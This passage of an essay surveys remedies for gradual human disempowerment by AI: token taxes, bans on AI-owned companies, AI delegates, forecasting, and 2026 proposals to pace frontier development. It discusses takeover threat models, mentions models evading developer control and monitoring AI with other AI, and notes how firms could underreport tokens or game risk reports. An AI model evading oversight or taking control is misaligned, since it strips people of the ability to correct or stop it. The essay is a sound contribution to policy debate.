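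AI companies would have a reason to underreport tokens, so the cloud company that runs the model would check the count in up to three stages. It would first compare the reported number with its own records, without looking inside the model. If that failed, it would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, an idea from Norway's oil taxes. As a last resort, outside auditors would examine how the model produced its text.

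Only the last stage would work today. A company can divide the same text into tokens in several valid ways, secretly substitute a cheaper model, or hide tokens that the model used for reasoning, and outsiders can't reliably detect this. If a business runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers, there is no cloud company to check it. Irwin and colleagues suggest research into monitoring the chips themselves, perhaps with an international register.

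The tax would also miss much of the automation that threatens people's influence. To avoid discouraging investment, it would apply only to AI services that final customers buy, so a company that replaced its clerks with AI would pay no tax on the tokens it used. If consumers spent $500 billion a year on AI and businesses spent $5 trillion, a 10% tax on the consumers' spending would raise $50 billion, or about $6 per person worldwide. Taxing the businesses as well would raise $67 per person. In Critch's production web, where automated companies mostly supply one another, the token tax would raise almost nothing. Irwin and colleagues limit their proposal to the period when people are still the main consumers, and note that governments would later have to tax the AI systems' capital instead.

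Tax revenue could support people while a country changed or switched off its AI systems, but only if the revenue didn't depend on those systems. If AI revenue funded half of a country's pensions, switching off the AI would halve the pensions. Irwin and colleagues worry that governments that rely on AI revenue would neglect their citizens, as some oil states do, so they want the tax in place before governments lose interest. But the tax would itself make governments more dependent on AI revenue.

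Competition between countries would limit the tax rate on AI companies, which might move their headquarters to countries with lower taxes. The United States has also threatened tariffs against European countries that taxed its digital companies. A large group of countries acting together, such as the EU, would be harder to intimidate.

### Forbidding AI to own things

If AI systems can't own anything, whatever they earn must belong to people. The law already has roughly this effect, so keeping it that way would require little sacrifice at first. But the rule may be easy to evade. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law lets a founder set up a company, bind it to follow an algorithm's instructions and then resign, leaving a company with no human members. Other scholars dispute this, but few founders would need to go so far, because one person could officially own ten thousand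 companies run by software and be paid a small salary to sign their forms.

A useful ban on automated companies would require every company to name a living person who can actually spend its money, and inspectors would have to check that she can. Governments have struggled to maintain even rules about naming who controls a company. In 2021 the United States passed a law requiring most small companies to report who owns or controls them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies. Automated companies could also move to countries with looser rules, much as shipowners register their ships in Panama.

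An ownership rule protects people's claim to the proceeds, which they would need to survive a break with the machines. It would not help the battery company's directors, because human shareholders already own the whole company.

### Delegates and forecasters

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest AI delegates, systems that argue and bargain for individual people as fast as other AI systems do. A delegate could read a 4,000-page tax bill overnight, tell a retired nurse that one clause would halve her pension, find 300,000 people with the same problem and negotiate an amendment for all of them. This would help people notice problems and agree with one another.

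The nurse's delegate would have to negotiate against other delegates. Irwin and colleagues use the term "agentic inequality" for differences in whether people have AI agents, how good those agents are and how many each person has. An insurer that wanted the clause to stay might have 50,000 agents. A delegate that had to ask the nurse before each concession would also lose deals to delegates that didn't have to ask, so she would be under the same pressure as the ten boards to stop checking. The delegate could threaten to withhold her vote, but threatening to withhold her work would give it no leverage if nobody needed that work.

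AI that makes forecasts for everybody has fewer of these problems. One reader of Critch's 2024 essay argued that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. On this view, they mainly lack agreement that the danger is real and about which policies would help, and AI could help them reach agreement on both faster.

There is some evidence that AI can help people agree. In a 2024 study by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, small groups in Britain discussed divisive political questions. They preferred an AI system's statement of their common ground to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and were less divided afterwards. But nobody in the groups had to give up money, whereas an agreement to slow automation would cost some companies a great deal.

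Forecasts are also easiest to trust when they cover the near future, where they matter least. If a system predicts that a hospital will close its last manual laboratory within a year, people can soon check whether it was right, but they can't do that with a warning about 2060. Competition should weaken forecasting less than it weakens the other remedies, since a country loses nothing by being better informed, though it might still lack the means to act on what it learns.

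### Industries that need living people

Critch has tried a different remedy by starting a health care company. It uses AI tools to collect a patient's medical records, research her questions and prepare her for appointments. More broadly, he hopes that industries that look after human bodies will stay strong enough to defend their customers. Hospitals and farms need living customers, so they would have a commercial reason to lobby against a factory that poisoned the drinking water, and they would have the influence to do so if they remained rich and well connected. They would also preserve the skills and equipment people need to survive without the rest of the automated economy.

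Health care makes up about 18% of American GDP, which gives it political influence today. One reader asked how such industries could keep that influence once people had no economic, political or military power to back it up. Critch replied that they couldn't. He wrote that humans must, almost by definition, keep some economic or political power over machines to avoid extinction. He added that humans still have some of that power in health care because they are its final customers.

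The plan is therefore a way to preserve power people already have, which they could gradually lose. Another reader objected that machines can multiply so fast that anything specific to humans soon becomes negligible. If American health care grew tenfold while the rest of the economy grew a hundredfold, its share would fall from 18% to about 2%. The health care sector also gets its income from patients, directly or through taxes and insurance, so it would weaken as they became poorer.

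A small industry can still have political power, though. Farming makes up less than 2% of the EU's economy, yet farm policy takes up almost a third of the EU's budget. But farmers can vote and block motorways with their tractors, and many other voters sympathise with them. Critch's plan could work for a long time in a country whose government still answered to its people. Those people might face higher prices, because industries with political power often use it to keep out competitors and charge more.

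### Slowing down together

Most of these remedies put a company or country at a disadvantage if its competitors don't adopt them too. In 2026 people inside the leading AI companies began to propose joint limits on AI development.

In July, 1,171 frontier lab employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that asks the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, who endorsed it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, points out that people could therefore sign even if they thought it was too early to intervene.

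Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law for the most advanced developers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the law's five principles. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as supervisors do in banks. Developers whose models passed certain levels of ability would have to show matching improvements in safety, though Amodei proposes no figures for those levels.

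The remaining principle is a speed limit. For 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a company could not use it to help build the next one, except for safety work. If each such model helped build the next, a 90-day wait would limit a company to about four a year, however fast the models worked. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls his company's measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

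In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. They accept that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond human understanding. Under their proposal, developers could move past each level of AI capability only after showing that they had adequate safeguards, beginning with the ability to monitor their models.

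They would measure ability partly by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. If a model gives the *N* tokens that actually come next probabilities of *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*).

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had suggested this measure a week earlier. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that he didn't specify what safety milestone developers would have to reach or who would verify it.

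After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI. He added that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's state news agency reported more generally that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed on human control only for decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

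In Congress, the FRONTIER Act is one of several bills that WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes. These proposals differ greatly in what would happen to somebody who ignored them:

| Proposal | Consequence of ignoring it |
|---|---|
| The employees' letter | None; it asks for tools that a later agreement could use |
| Amodei's outline | If it became law, regulators could block a model's training, release or internal use |
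| Altman and Brockman's limits | They name no penalty and nobody to impose one |
| FRONTIER Act | If it became law, the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development, and the company could face civil or criminal penalties |
| The Trump–Xi statements | Neither government has announced any |

The military statements only affirm formal control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide which actions count as major. An officer who pressed "approve" every two seconds might satisfy Bessent's wording, and no satellite could distinguish him from one who had studied the plans. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes the two countries' September agreement on a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel is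 more modest but more practical, since it could help each side notice trouble in the other's systems.

Even the proposals with legal force might not stop a gradual loss of control. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend development applies to an "imminent catastrophic risk". Anthropic's draft bill is narrower, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, and a federal judge would have to order the halt. The battery company's software wouldn't meet these conditions, because it isn't evading anyone's control and poses no imminent danger to life. The AI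 Kill Switch Act would make developers maintain ways to shut their systems down, but this wouldn't help the city with three days of food, which already has a reliable off switch that it can't safely use.

Amodei's outline covers more kinds of danger, and slower progress would give people more time to notice problems and agree on a response. But the outline concerns building new models, and companies could still hand over as much of their work as they liked to their existing models.

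Companies might also satisfy the rules without becoming safer. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz worries that a reluctant company could easily game its risk reports. He also thinks outside evaluators haven't received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

### Does anybody have a plan?

Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Mowshowitz made a similar complaint in December 2026 in *Being Against Handoverism*. He argues that the leaders of most AI companies reject "handoverism", the idea of deliberately letting AI systems take charge, but have no better plan. The only less bad alternative he knows of is not building superintelligent AI.

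Amodei, whom Mowshowitz quotes, denies wanting to hand control to AI. He thinks the case against autocracy applies equally to government by AI, since people shouldn't give up self-determination even if AI would make better decisions. Boaz Barak wants people to stay in charge by using well-behaved AI systems to monitor the others and keep ahead of them. But Mowshowitz points out that this requires a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce.

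Some of the proposals are more concrete than they were in 2025. The token tax now includes an auditing procedure, and Amodei's speed limit includes a number of days. But the tax is meant for a period when people still do most of the buying, and the speed limit for the period when companies are building ever more capable models. Neither includes a way for people to redirect an economy that machines already run, so Kulveit and colleagues' claim still holds.

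The lack of a plan is less damning than it sounds, because people have solved problems for which they had no plan at first. When chemists first warned about chlorofluorocarbons in 1974, governments had no treaty to limit them and took 13 years to agree on one. But it helped that only a small number of companies made the chemicals, substitutes were within reach, and no country expected to dominate the world by making more.

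### What strong measures could cost

Slowing AI development could delay medical advances. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year, and if faster research would save one in twenty of them, a year's delay would mean 3 million more deaths. But if the delay also lowered the chance of everyone dying by 0.04 percentage points, it would still, on average, save more of the people now alive than it would kill. Nobody can measure the risk that finely, so the case for delay depends on whether people would use the year to make AI safer.

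Any government able to enforce a strict limit would also be able to abuse it. Freedom Bunker quotes the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, who complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, worries, conversely, that the industry will end up regulating itself, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Others think slowing down is not enough. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

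A ban might need more and more surveillance as computers improve. One commenter on Critch's 2024 essay expected that, within about ten years, ordinary home computers would be able to run AI that improves itself. Governments would then have to confiscate powerful personal computers, block encrypted messages and inspect one another's secret military sites. A government with such powers could easily watch its opponents too, and citizens might lose control of the state. Another commenter replied that even a one-year pause would greatly improve humanity's chances, and a short pause wouldn't need most of these measures.

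Amodei opposes a pause mainly because an authoritarian state might overtake the democracies. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most, so if China continued at full speed, Anthropic's six-week delay would use up 12% to 23% of that lead. He would protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips. But restrictions also give China a reason to make its own chips, which Bessent says it is trying to do. The restrictions may give the US time to slow down, but they could also make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate.

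Trump said in September that because the United States was well ahead, it would not be "putting on brakes". If it won't slow down while it is ahead, it is unlikely to do so once a rival has caught up.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that drastic measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies, such as electricity. They would rather reduce uncertainty about AI and make society resilient to whatever goes wrong. They expect people to stay in control without drastic measures. Critch would dispute this, but resilience would be useful even if he is right. Resilience is largely the ability to survive a shock, and most of the 2026 proposals do little to protect that ability.

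Some resilience is cheap. Switzerland makes companies hold enough staple food to last the country about three to four months, at a cost of less than 20 francs per resident a year. With reserves like these, the city that needs three months to rebuild its manual food deliveries could switch its AI off. It wouldn't need a treaty first, and the expense to its businesses would be very small. But it would still need people who knew how to organise the deliveries before the food ran out.
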